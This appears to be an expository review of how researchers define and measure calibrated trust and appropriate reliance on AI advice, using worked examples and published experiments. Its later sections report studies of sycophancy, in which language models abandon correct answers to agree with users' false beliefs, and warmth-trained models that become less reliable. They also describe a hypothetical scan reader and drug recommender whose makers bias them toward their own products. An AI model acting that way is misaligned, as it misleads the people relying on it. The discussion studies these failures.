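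Answering 0% wins because of how Henrique and Santos score the answers. For a defendant whose risk really is 30%, an answer of 30% averages 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 points, while 0% averages 70. Noti and Chen also used a score of one minus the squared error, which is highest on average when the answer matches the true risk. On that score, 30% averages 0.79 and 0% averages 0.70. On the Update data, answering 0% for everyone would score about 0.68, compared with 0.77 for people with the AI's help and 0.72 for another group who worked without any advice. The apparent gain from better trust therefore becomes a loss under this score. A program that always answers 0% would also be useless as a guide to trust, because it would mark every estimate above 0% as untrustworthy.

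The colonoscopy result is more promising. The neural network's accuracy works out to about 96%, compared with 87% for the AI and 85% for doctors with the AI's advice. The network also had information relevant to whom to trust, including the doctors' expertise and how confident the doctor and the AI were. But the 8,619 diagnoses covered only 504 lesions, so each lesion came up about 17 times. If the AI's confidence had a distinctive value for each video, the network might have recognised some of the videos. A test on new lesions would show how much of the gain remains.

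### Why perfect discrimination makes an adviser unnecessary

Even if a program worked perfectly, the ideal itself would still have a problem. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who knows what the AI said and whether it is right knows the answer. If the AI reports a tumour and the doctor knows that it is wrong, she knows there is no tumour. Conversely, a doctor who already knows whether there is a tumour can tell whether the AI is right. User C scores 100 out of 100, but if she can tell whether the AI is right because she understands the questions, she would score 100 without it.

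The same holds for people who judge the AI imperfectly. Someone who judges correctly in 84 cases out of 100 whether the AI is right can turn those judgements into 84 correct answers. Her skill at judging the AI is the same as her skill at the task once she has seen the AI's answer. By this standard, a person becomes better calibrated simply by getting more answers right, which leaves nothing for trust to explain. Lee and See thought people need trust because they can't check everything a complex system does, but that reason doesn't apply to User C, who can.

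One might object that User C could know about the AI without knowing about the questions. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates this situation. Its 200 participants saw a picture of dots with an AI's judgement and confidence, and had to say whether the AI was "Correct" or "Wrong". The dot counts were identical, so the picture couldn't help, and participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its being right. The AI is indispensable in such a task because its confidence is the only evidence anyone has.

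The best strategy was to call the AI correct whenever its confidence exceeded a cut-off of 0.5 in the standard condition, or 0.75 when the AI was overconfident. But even someone who has learned the cut-off will make mistakes if some wrong answers come with high confidence and some right ones with low confidence. To judge every answer correctly, they would need a sign that always separates right answers from wrong ones. If such a sign existed, the AI's designers could use it to reverse every wrong answer. The AI would then always be right, and the person would only have to follow it.

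On yes-or-no questions, then, User C either doesn't need the AI or has one whose errors its designers could remove. The argument is weaker for open-ended questions. An AI might suggest a rare disease that the doctor would not have thought of, and she might immediately see that it is right because it fits every symptom. The ideal makes most sense for problems like this, where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. None of the three datasets contains such problems. The dating and colonoscopy questions have only two possible answers, and nobody can check an estimate of a defendant's risk when it is made.

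### When both opinions are wrong

With more than two possible answers, perfect trust may not be enough to get everything right. Suppose an AI and a person each answer 100 questions with five options each. The AI gets 80 right and the person 72, and both are wrong on 6. If she always knows which of the two opinions to trust, she gets 94 right. On the other six, even if she knows that both opinions are wrong, she still has at least three options to guess from. If she gets all six wrong, her T is 6, and Henrique and Santos would attribute the loss to miscalibrated trust, although no way of trusting the two opinions could have prevented it.

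Lu and Yin's first experiment shows how much shared errors can limit a person's score, even on yes-or-no questions. In every group, the AI was right on 14 of the first 20 cases, and so was the majority of people. The groups differed in how often the AI and the majority were wrong on the same case. In the low-agreement group this never happened, so a typical participant who always chose the better opinion could have scored 20. It happened on three cases in the medium-agreement group and six in the high-agreement group, so the best possible scores there were 17 and 14. To score higher, a typical participant would have had to reject an answer that she and the AI both gave.

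These shared errors probably account for around 40% of the high-agreement group's T of 863. Lu and Yin chose cases on which at least 80% of people in a pilot study gave the same answer. If the group's 80 participants answered similarly, the six shared errors led to about 384 wrong first answers. The AI then confirmed each of these, and few people would change an answer that the AI has just confirmed.

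Noti and Chen's Omniscient group provides a cleaner test, because the program showed the AI's estimate only when it was better than the person's own. The 3,940 answers in Henrique and Santos's data match the number of these cases. Someone who knew which opinion was better would have adopted the AI's estimate every time, but her T would still have been 158,650, compared with the participants' 180,030. Better choices between the two opinions could therefore have removed at most 12% of the distance. The rest arose because the AI's estimates, though better, were still far from the outcomes.

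The measure would be more informative if G were the reward for the better of the two opinions instead of the best possible reward. T in the Omniscient data would then be 21,380. T would not apply to the doctors' first diagnoses, because the doctors had not yet seen any advice from the AI to trust or distrust. Henrique and Santos report a T of 3,390 for those diagnoses.

### Bad luck

Changing G in this way would not remove the effect of chance on T. Imagine 100 defendants who each have a 10% risk of violating the terms of release. The AI estimates a 10% risk for each of them, the person agrees, and both are exactly right. Ten defendants then violate the terms. Each violation adds 90 points to T and each of the other 90 cases adds 10, for a total of 1,800. T would be zero only if the person had answered 100% for those ten defendants and 0% for everyone else. If nothing distinguished the ten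 beforehand, no amount of experience with the AI would have made that possible.

Noti and Chen trained a program to predict whether the AI's estimate or the person's would turn out closer to the truth, and used it to decide when to show advice in the Learned group. Given the facts of the case and both estimates, the program was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for showing advice at random. A better program might be right more often, but neither a person nor a program can predict with certainty how a defendant will behave after release.

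T also depends on luck in individual decisions. Two doctors may see identical scans, receive the same advice and follow it for the same good reasons. If one patient turns out to have a tumour that the scan didn't show, only that patient's doctor has a positive T, even though both doctors trusted the system equally.

### The ideal as a limit

Henrique and Santos could reply that a limit can be useful even if nobody reaches it. They point out that T is what bandit researchers call cumulative regret, the reward someone missed by not making the best choice each time. Researchers compare programs by how much regret they have, without expecting any program to have none, and one could compare people in the same way.

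For people who answer the same questions with the same AI, T correctly ranks User B first, then User A, then User D. But T is just 100 minus the score, so their scores of 84, 80 and 68 already give that order.

Comparisons between different AIs are less reliable, although Henrique and Santos say that T is independent of how well each agent performs. User A trusts the AI at 0.8 and follows all its answers. If an update raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%, her T falls from 20 to 10 although her trust hasn't changed. She was calibrated before the update by Lee and See's standard and now undertrusts the AI, but by Henrique and Santos's measure she is now half as far from perfect calibration.

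T also doesn't measure how much of the distance anyone could close. User A could reduce her T from 20 to 16 by learning what User B knows about the two kinds of question. Removing the remaining 16 would take knowledge that neither of them has. A designer who sees only the total of 20 can't tell these two parts apart. Engineers compare engines with a maximum efficiency that no engine reaches, but they calculate it from the temperatures between which the engine runs. A comparable limit for trust would depend on what the person could have known when she decided. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses such a benchmark, which follows either the person or the AI, whichever has the higher expected score.

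## Making the best use of the information available

Someone who acts sensibly on good information will still sometimes be wrong. Another view of perfect calibration allows for this by comparing a person with an ideal reasoner who has the same information. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of people who see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Suppose getting soaked is four times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Then a person should take one whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, and that decision is correct even if the day stays dry.

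### Judging the strategy or the outcome

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies the same idea to advice from an AI. Under *outcome-graded reliance*, people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Under *strategy-graded reliance*, they rely on it appropriately if they accept its answer whenever they should expect it to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

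Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy behind a decision rather than its outcome. Nobody can grade an outcome in advance, and under outcome grading, a patient who chose the best doctor in the world would have chosen inappropriately if the treatment happened to fail. Identical decisions can also get opposite grades, for instance if a lender follows an AI's advice to approve two loan applications with the same details and only one borrower repays.

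Researchers still judge reliance by its outcomes, for example in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures. According to the review, people who follow every answer of a more accurate system may perform better, but their reliance is not appropriate because they are merely complying. Fok and Weld would first consider what those people knew. Someone who knows only that the AI answers 80 questions in 100 correctly and that she answers 72 has no better strategy than to follow it every time.

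With more information, a person can better decide when to trust another agent. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it gets the exposure wrong there. A person who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive answers and check only the negative ones. Fok and Weld think an AI's explanation seldom helps much unless it lets the person verify the answer, as a path drawn through a maze does.

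### The rational benchmark

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman turn the strategic view into a measurement. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the facts of a case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and must choose between the two answers. She knows how often each is right in cases that look like this one, but not which is right this time. If all errors are equally bad, she follows the AI when it is more likely than the person to be right.

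In the example of the 100 questions, User B follows this rule by relying on the AI for familiar questions and on herself for unfamiliar ones. Someone who knows only whether a question is familiar can't expect to score higher than her 84. None of her 16 errors is a failure of trust, because each time she relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right.

Guo and colleagues call the 84 the *rational benchmark*. Their *rational baseline* is the score from always following whichever party is better overall, here the AI, which scores 80. The difference of 4 points is the most that combining the two can add. It can't be negative because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, a decision-maker can always ignore a signal. The benchmark and the baseline both come from earlier work on charts and graphs, *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*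 (2023).

### Relying too much and failing to tell cases apart

To find out where people lose points, Guo and colleagues first measure a person's *reliance level*, the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's answer. They leave out cases where she and the AI agree, because her final answer then doesn't show whether she followed the AI.

Suppose the person and the AI disagree on 40 of the 100 questions, 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar. The AI is right in 16 of the familiar disagreements and 8 of the unfamiliar ones, and the person is right in the rest. They agree on the other 60 questions and are both right on 56 of them, which matches the totals of 80 for the AI and 72 for the person. The rational decision-maker follows the AI only in the 20 familiar disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 50%. Someone who follows the AI in more than half of the disagreements over-relies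 on it, and someone who follows it in fewer under-relies.

User D, who trusts the AI on the wrong kind of question, also has a reliance level of 50%. Her score is only 68 because she follows the AI in the wrong 20 disagreements. To detect this, Guo and colleagues work out the best score available to someone with the same reliance level. The gap between the rational benchmark and this best score is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between this best score and the person's actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

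A new user, User E, shows both losses. She follows the AI in 15 of the 20 disagreements of each kind, and she is no more likely to follow it when it is right than when it is wrong. She scores 78. With the same reliance level of 75%, she could have scored 82 by following the AI in all 20 familiar disagreements and only 10 of the unfamiliar ones.

| User | Reliance level | Score | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
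|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80 | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 50% | 68 | 84 | 0 | 16 |
| E | 75% | 78 | 82 | 2 | 4 |

The table gives the losses in points. Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the 4 points that combining can add, so they can compare different tasks.

User E also illustrates a contradiction that Guo and colleagues see in outcome grading. She does better than she would alone but worse than the AI, which suggests that she relies on it too little. But when she and the AI disagree, she accepts 12 of its wrong answers and rejects only 6 of its right ones, which suggests that she relies on it too much. She over-relies by the rational benchmark, but that accounts for only 2 of the 6 points she loses.

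Measuring the two losses doesn't directly show how to reduce them. User A's loss is all reliance loss, but following the AI less often wouldn't necessarily help her. If she followed it in a random half of the disagreements, her score would fall from 80 to 76. She needs to know which particular questions to answer herself. Guo and colleagues concede that in practice an intervention aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

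### Three experiments against the benchmark

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so people had almost no chance of outperforming the AI by working with it.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) used an AI about as accurate as their participants on multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. People who had the AI's advice did better than either the AI alone or people without it. Adding explanations of the advice did not improve performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people over-relied, but found that this accounted for very little of the shortfall in performance,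 nearly all of which was discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise the questions on which the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting people's overall trust.

In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought how often they followed the AI closer to the right level, without helping them tell when to follow it.

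The estimated size of these losses depends on how the benchmark is calculated. If every case is different, there are no identical cases from which to estimate the AI's chance of being right. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the recorded cases as if they were the only possible ones, so their simulated decision-maker in effect knows the outcomes. They acknowledge that this gives an upper bound. For the 100 questions, the benchmark would be 96 instead of 84, because the decision-maker would pick the right side in all 40 disagreements, and User B would seem to have lost 12 points. This brings back the ideal of always knowing who is right, at least when the two parties disagree.

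Guo and colleagues also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and they report that it supports the same conclusions. That makes it credible that discrimination was the main problem in Bansal's experiment, but how much better people could have done is less certain. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) later used a related method and also found a large shortfall. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the information value available in the task, and people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions carried only about 30%.

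### Putting the rule into an interface

Ma and colleagues tried to help people follow an AI when it was more likely to be right than they were. Participants used a person's age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI gave a confidence for each of its own predictions. Ma and colleagues chose cases on which that confidence was calibrated, and the AI was right on 70% of them.

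Estimating the participant's own chance was harder. Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. A program inferred a set of if-then rules from her answers, and she could edit any rule that didn't match how she thought. For each new case, the program found the ten most similar cases in a dataset where it knew the incomes, used her rules to predict what she would have answered, and checked those answers. It then computed

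chance of being right = average of [w × c + (1 − w) × 0.5], with w = 2/(2 + d)

over the ten cases. Here c is 1 if her predicted answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and d is the distance between that case and the new one. A very similar case counts almost fully, while a very different one counts as little more than a coin toss.

In a trial with 30 people, the edited rules predicted 80.7% of their later answers, and the estimated chances correlated moderately with people's actual accuracy (r = 0.48). In the crucial cases, where only one of the two parties was right, the method favoured that party 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the usual method, which trusts the AI whenever its confidence exceeds 0.7.

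For the main experiment Ma and colleagues recruited 300 people, of whom 293 finished and 289 passed the attention checks. Each judged 20 more cases in one of five conditions. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's prediction with its confidence. The other three groups used interfaces built on the estimates:

- *Direct Display* showed both estimated chances next to the AI's prediction.
- *Adaptive Workflow* asked for the participant's own answer first if her estimated chance was higher, and otherwise showed the AI's prediction at once.
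- *Adaptive Recommendation* always showed an explanation of the AI's prediction, but hid the prediction itself if her estimated chance was higher.

| Condition | Accuracy | Compared with AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 72.1% | – |
| AI confidence | 72.0% | – |
| Direct Display | 75.8% | p = 0.078 |
| Adaptive Workflow | 76.7% | p = 0.027 |
| Adaptive Recommendation | 75.4% | p = 0.078 |

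People using any of the three interfaces did better than the AI or people working alone, but only Adaptive Workflow significantly outperformed showing the AI's confidence, by 4.7 points, or about one question in 20. The gain came mainly from people agreeing with the AI less often when it was wrong. Ma and colleagues found no significant difference when it was right. They think the gain was modest partly because there were few cases that only the person or only the AI could get right.

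The estimates may not have produced the gain. Adaptive Workflow and Adaptive Recommendation both made people think for themselves more often, and that alone may reduce agreement with wrong advice. A group that always answered before seeing the advice would have shown whether it matters in which cases the interface asks people to do so. Direct Display is a cleaner test of the estimates because it changed only what people saw. In that condition, about a quarter of participants said they ignored the numbers, and about as many doubted that a program could estimate their ability.

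The interfaces could also do harm. When the AI had low confidence but was right, people with Adaptive Recommendation did worse than those who saw the AI's confidence. Ma and colleagues think people who often could not see the AI's advice got used to doing without it.

### When two opinions rest on the same evidence

The rational decision-maker picks one of two answers, but a doctor who is 80% sure that a patient has a tumour can also use the AI's opinion to adjust her confidence. How much she should adjust it depends on whether the AI's opinion is based on anything she hadn't noticed.

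*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this with log-odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Bayes's rule combines two opinions by adding their log-odds if the opinions rest on separate evidence and both answers were equally likely beforehand. *Trust* in this model describes behaviour. It is the factor by which a person scales the AI's log-odds when she combines them with her own. Someone with a trust of 1 who ignores any overlap in evidence takes the AI's probability at face value.

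Adding the log-odds of the person's and the AI's opinions counts their shared evidence twice. Kong and colleagues define the overlap λ as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the two are equally capable, the person should multiply each opinion's log-odds by 1/(1 + λ) before adding them.

Suppose the doctor and an equally capable AI each put the chance of a tumour at 80%.

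| Overlap | Weight on each opinion | Combined log-odds | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.77 | 94% |
| Half | 2/3 | 1.85 | 86% |
| Complete | 1/2 | 1.39 | 80% |

If the AI and the doctor used exactly the same evidence, the AI has only repeated what she already knew, so she should be no surer than before. If surgery makes sense only when the doctor is more than 90% sure, and half the evidence is shared, she will operate when she should order another test if she adds the two opinions together.

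*Correlation neglect*, the failure to allow for overlap in evidence, can make advice harmful. Suppose a person is right 84% of the time, an AI is right 69% of the time, and the person already has 90% of the AI's evidence. By Kong and colleagues' formula, adding the AI's log-odds at face value lowers her accuracy to 83%, while scaling them by 0.25 brings it back to 84%. Too little trust can therefore protect someone who doesn't notice the overlap, and Kong and colleagues conclude that a trust of 1 is not always the right target. To make the best use of an AI's stated probabilities, even perfectly accurate ones, a person needs to know how they relate to her own evidence.

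Kong and colleagues also applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset of people answering multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning with one of two models from 2024, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Advice raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. Overlap was small, about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so double counting could do little harm. People's estimated trust was only 0.285, meaning they gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight that Bayes's rule would.

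However, the participants may not have had that evidence. Kong and colleagues calculated the AI's log-odds from its accuracy on each question over as many as 50 attempts, while a participant saw its response without that record. The researchers assume that the response conveyed the same information as the record. If it didn't, some of the apparent undertrust was reasonable caution.

A simulation by Kong and colleagues supports this reading. Wherever a participant and the AI disagreed, the simulation replaced her final answer with whichever of their two answers was more likely to be right, given her stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. This raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 points but lowered it with Llama by 1.4. How well this rule works depends on the information used to estimate the two chances it compares. It lacked information that the participants had, since they had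 read Llama's answers and could judge its reasoning.

### Whether people can know their own chances

One objection to the strategic rule is that people rarely know how likely they are to be right. In a small study, Ma and colleagues found no statistical relation between participants' confidence and their accuracy. Fok and Weld accept that someone who follows the rule with poor estimates may do worse than she would otherwise. User D might be such a person if she follows the rule but misjudges which questions she is good at.

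The reply is that researchers use the benchmark to measure how well people do, not to tell them what to do. Researchers can compute both chances from records if the right answers eventually become known, and the participant doesn't have to estimate anything. Hullman and colleagues treat a participant's performance as an attempt at the ideal, so researchers can use a shortfall to look for its cause. She may have started with wrong expectations, misread the display, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or chosen badly despite having the right beliefs. On this view, User D's ignorance of her own strengths is one of the things the benchmark should detect.

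The reply works only if people had some way to know better. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can't call a decision biased unless participants had enough information to work out the best one. They examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI help. In 39 of these, the researchers claimed to find flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information in at least one condition. In a hypothetical study of the kind they criticise, people decide whether to book flights knowing that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are delayed.

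The same condition applies to self-knowledge. Ma's participants saw the right answers to only two practice cases, so they had little evidence of how good they were. Whether User A is perfectly calibrated also depends on what she could have learned. If she had seen enough marked answers to notice that she beats the AI on unfamiliar questions, she lost 4 points by following it on all 100 questions. But 80 was the best she could do if she had seen only the two overall scores.

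## Trusting for the right reasons, and not for ability alone

User A trusts the AI at 0.8, and it is right on 80 questions in 100, so her trust is correct for the system as a whole. This would be true whether she had looked up its score or just liked the way it writes, and whether or not the company behind the AI wanted her to get the right answers. Several authors think that her reasons and the company's intentions both matter, so a definition of calibrated trust that mentions only capability is incomplete.

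### Ability, integrity and benevolence

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) base trust between people on three qualities of the trustee. *Ability* is the trustee's skill at the task. *Integrity* is how closely the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable, and *benevolence* is how closely the trustee's intentions match the trustor's. A financial adviser who knows the market well but recommends whichever fund pays him the most commission has ability but lacks benevolence. An adviser who forges a document to get a client the loan she needs is benevolent but lacks integrity.

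Software doesn't have principles or intentions in the ordinary sense, so Lee and See use a parallel set of terms from Lee and Moray (1992). *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people use it as intended. For software that reads medical scans, performance is the share it gets right. Process includes whether it examines the tissue or relies on an accidental clue, such as which hospital took the scan. Purpose includes whether the company built it to find tumours or to sell follow-up tests.

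Purpose differs slightly from benevolence. Lee and See expect that operators who know what the automation was designed to achieve will trust it to achieve those goals, but the operators' own goals may be different. Their definition of purpose partly addresses this by including whether the trustee has a motive to lie.

Lee and See report that trust with several of these bases tends to be stable, while trust with only one can be volatile. They also report that trust based on understanding an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based on its reliability alone. For both claims, they cite research on relationships between people. Stable trust can still be inaccurate. For example, a doctor who is sure of a company's good intentions may be slow to notice that its software has got worse.

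### Appropriate trust and calibrated trust

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 articles from 2012 to mid-2022. "Calibrated trust" was the most common term, in 16 of them, but authors defined it and its relatives in different ways. One article even equated appropriate trust with the accuracy of participants' final decisions. Mehrotra and colleagues' own definition is that trust is appropriate when

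T(belief) = TW

Here T(belief) is how trustworthy the person thinks the AI is, and TW is how trustworthy it actually is. The equation works for ability alone or for all three of Mayer's qualities, but combining three qualities into a single total can hide errors. A doctor who overrates a system's ability and underrates its maker's honesty might still arrive at the right total because the two errors offset each other.

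Mehrotra and colleagues use *calibrated trust* only for trust that has also gone through a process in which repeated experience reduces overtrust and undertrust. Trust can be appropriate without that process, for instance when the doctor who expects all medical software to be right 90% of the time happens to use a program that is.

### Two users with the same level of trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, ask what causes a person's trust. They use *contract* to mean whatever the person trusts the AI to do, such as answer correctly or treat different groups of people equally. An AI is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is *warranted* if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the AI's capability would change the trust. If a person trusts an AI's predictions because of its attractive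 interface, her trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the predictions got worse.

Suppose an AI answers medical questions in clear, confident prose and is right 90% of the time. User R checks each answer against the eventual diagnosis and sets her trust to the share of the last 200 answers that were right, currently 180 out of 200, or 0.9. User T never checks, but places 0.9 trust in anyone who writes like an experienced consultant, as the AI does. Both have exactly the right level of trust and a Brier score of 0.09. An update then lowers the AI's accuracy to 70% without changing its prose.

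| | AI's accuracy | User R's trust | User T's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 answers later | 70% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 200 answers later | 70% | 0.70 | 0.90 |

If each user would be right 75% of the time without the AI, both should stop following it as soon as the update arrives. User R stops after about 150 answers, when her trust falls below 0.75. From then on she is right 75% of the time, while User T keeps following the AI and is right 70% of the time. If the update had made the AI's prose clumsy without changing its accuracy, User T's trust would have dropped for no good reason and User R's would have stayed the same.

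To test for warranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in an AI, making the AI better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The amount their trust changes indicates how much of it is warranted.

The result depends on how researchers change the AI. If an update made it produce gibberish, User T would stop trusting it too, and her trust would seem to be warranted, so a fair test of her has to leave the prose unchanged. The size of the change in trust can also mislead. Someone who cut her trust from 0.9 to 0.3 because accuracy had slipped to 85% would show more change than User R, but she would now badly undertrust the AI. The test can show that capability affects trust, but researchers still have to check whether the new level of trust is right.

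Lee and See's account already covers much of this under the name "resolution". If User T tried three equally fluent systems of different accuracy, she would trust them all at 0.9, so her trust has poor resolution. The requirement that trust be warranted extends this idea to different versions of one system, including versions that nobody has built. If the system never changes, User T's reasons for trusting it do her no harm, and Jacovi and colleagues accept that unwarranted trust in a trustworthy AI will not be betrayed. Mehrotra and colleagues likewise allow that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, and give the example of a shopper who trusts a website because of its polished design.

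*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) recommends avoiding unwarranted distrust as well as unwarranted trust. If a patient ignores a program because she dislikes its mechanical voice, her distrust is unwarranted, even if the program happens to be bad.

An AI's record is one good basis for trust, and an understanding of its reasoning is another. Jacovi and colleagues call trust like User R's *extrinsic*, because it comes from the AI's observed behaviour. They call trust *intrinsic* when it comes from understanding the AI's true reasoning process and finding that the AI reasons as it should. User T can't claim intrinsic trust just because the AI's answers read like careful arguments, since a persuasive argument may not be how the AI reached its answer.

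### Cognitive and emotional trust

In a 2020 review, Glikson and Woolley distinguish *cognitive trust*, which rests on a judgement about whether the AI is competent and reliable, from *emotional trust*, which rests on feelings such as liking. They found that an AI's reliability, transparency, physical presence and apparent responsiveness were important for cognitive trust, while human-like features mattered particularly for emotional trust.

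They also found that trust develops differently for different kinds of AI. People tended to trust robots little at first and more after working with them. With virtual agents, such as chatbots, and with AI embedded in other software, where users may not notice it, trust tended to start high and fall with experience. The fall would make sense if early trust came from something other than the system's record. But most of the evidence came from short experiments with small samples, so it may not show how trust develops over years of use.

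An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar split. When participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read an AI's response, human-like features raised their moral trust in the AI by 0.39 points on a rating scale but did not significantly change their trust in its performance.

Emotional trust is sometimes warranted. A doctor may feel at ease with a program because it has worked well for her for ten years, and the feeling would probably fade if the program began to fail. Emotional trust becomes a problem when a system can make people feel at ease even if it performs badly.

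### An able system that flatters

Language models often agree with a user's false beliefs, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. They measure it by asking a question twice, once by itself and once with a false belief added, such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's London." A model that answers only the first version correctly has the ability to answer but doesn't always use it.

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao in this way. All three gave wrong answers that matched the user's false belief. The effect was large when a model had been uncertain at first. With reasoning switched on, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's became wrong answers that agreed with the user. An instruction meant to prevent sycophancy did not make DeepSeek or Doubao more accurate.

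Training a model to sound pleasant can even make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after they were trained to sound warmer. When users stated false beliefs, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. Their error rate was also 6.8 points higher on the plain questions, so flattery doesn't explain all of the errors. But someone who judges by tone, like User T, might well have trusted the warm models more.

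Flattery also seems to raise trust directly. In the experiment on personal conflicts, sycophantic responses raised participants' trust in the AI's performance by 0.46 points and their moral trust by 0.59. If people could detect flattery, their moral trust would probably have fallen. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites another study in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

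According to research summarised in *SWAY* (2026), sycophancy makes people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. This can happen through the double counting that Kong and colleagues describe, if a person mistakes the AI's repetition of her own view for separate evidence.

### Whether insincerity is only lower reliability

Someone who thinks trust should match capability alone can reply that a flattering system is right less often, so people should trust it less, and they don't need to know its motives to do so. User R would lower her trust as the wrong answers came in, just as she did after the update.

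The answer works for the overall level of trust. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. An AI that hasn't heard her answers gets 90 right, including 26 of the 30 that she gets wrong. When she states her answers first, the AI switches to her answer in half of their disagreements. It abandons 13 right answers and, by luck, 3 wrong ones, so it now gets 80 right. If she lowers her trust to 0.8, she is calibrated, and she scores 80 by following every answer.

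However, the AI is now less useful than its accuracy suggests. It corrects only 13 of her 30 mistakes, while a sincere AI that was right 80% of the time, whether or not she was right, would correct 24. Even if she always knew whether to follow her own opinion or the AI's, she could score only 83 with the flatterer, compared with 94 with the sincere AI. The two AIs are equally capable by the usual measure, but the flatterer fails mostly when she is wrong and needs help.

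A defender of the capability view could measure accuracy separately for questions on which the person is wrong. Lee and See recommend this kind of specificity, and it would expose the flatterer, but sometimes there is no record of such cases. Jacovi and colleagues would require the cases in User R's record to resemble those in which she will rely on the AI in future for the record to support her trust. If she built her record by asking neutral questions, her trust of 0.9 is warranted, because the AI's performance caused it, but it is too high once she starts stating her opinions.

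Past accuracy is least informative when the interests of the user and the AI's maker diverge for the first time. Suppose a program has recommended the right drug 90% of the time, and its owner then begins to sell a drug of its own. The owner had nothing to gain from a wrong recommendation in the earlier cases, so they don't show whether the program will favor the new drug. A doctor who knows about the owner's interest can be cautious from the first recommendation, while one who relies only on the record has to wait for mistakes that harm her patients.

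In this example, motive matters because it helps predict accuracy, so the capability view can still be right about what trust should match. It goes wrong only if it treats the record as the only evidence. Motive is not always a good guide, either. The models that researchers trained to be warmer made more errors, though the researchers need not have wanted this. A user who knew only that a system's designers meant well could still trust it too much. It would help more to know how the system was trained, for instance that training had rewarded a warm manner.

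Motive can matter even when accuracy stays the same. If a company tunes its scan reader to favour findings that call for the company's own follow-up test, the reader may miss fewer tumours but raise more false alarms. Some patients may prefer that balance, but the company would have chosen it for the income.

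## Decisions that have no known right answer

A biopsy can show whether a scan reader missed a tumour, but no test can show how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more tumour, because that depends on how much each outcome matters to the patient. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that people now bring AI systems many decisions that have no known right answer, and that researchers are wrong to treat calibrated trust as the general aim.

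### The hiker and the storm

In their example, a hiker in unfamiliar country reaches a fork in the trail. Fog hides both paths and a thunderstorm is coming. She consults an AI tool trained on hiking data, which recommends the left path because it is shorter. The left path is in fact shorter, so she takes it. But it has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

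Her trust seems faultless, since she believed a true statement from a reliable source. Benk and Sokol ask whether her choice was good because the tool was trustworthy or bad because she got hurt, and whether the tool's designer and the doctor treating her would agree. They think the quality of her decision depended mainly on how she handled her uncertainty. She could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or called a more experienced hiker.

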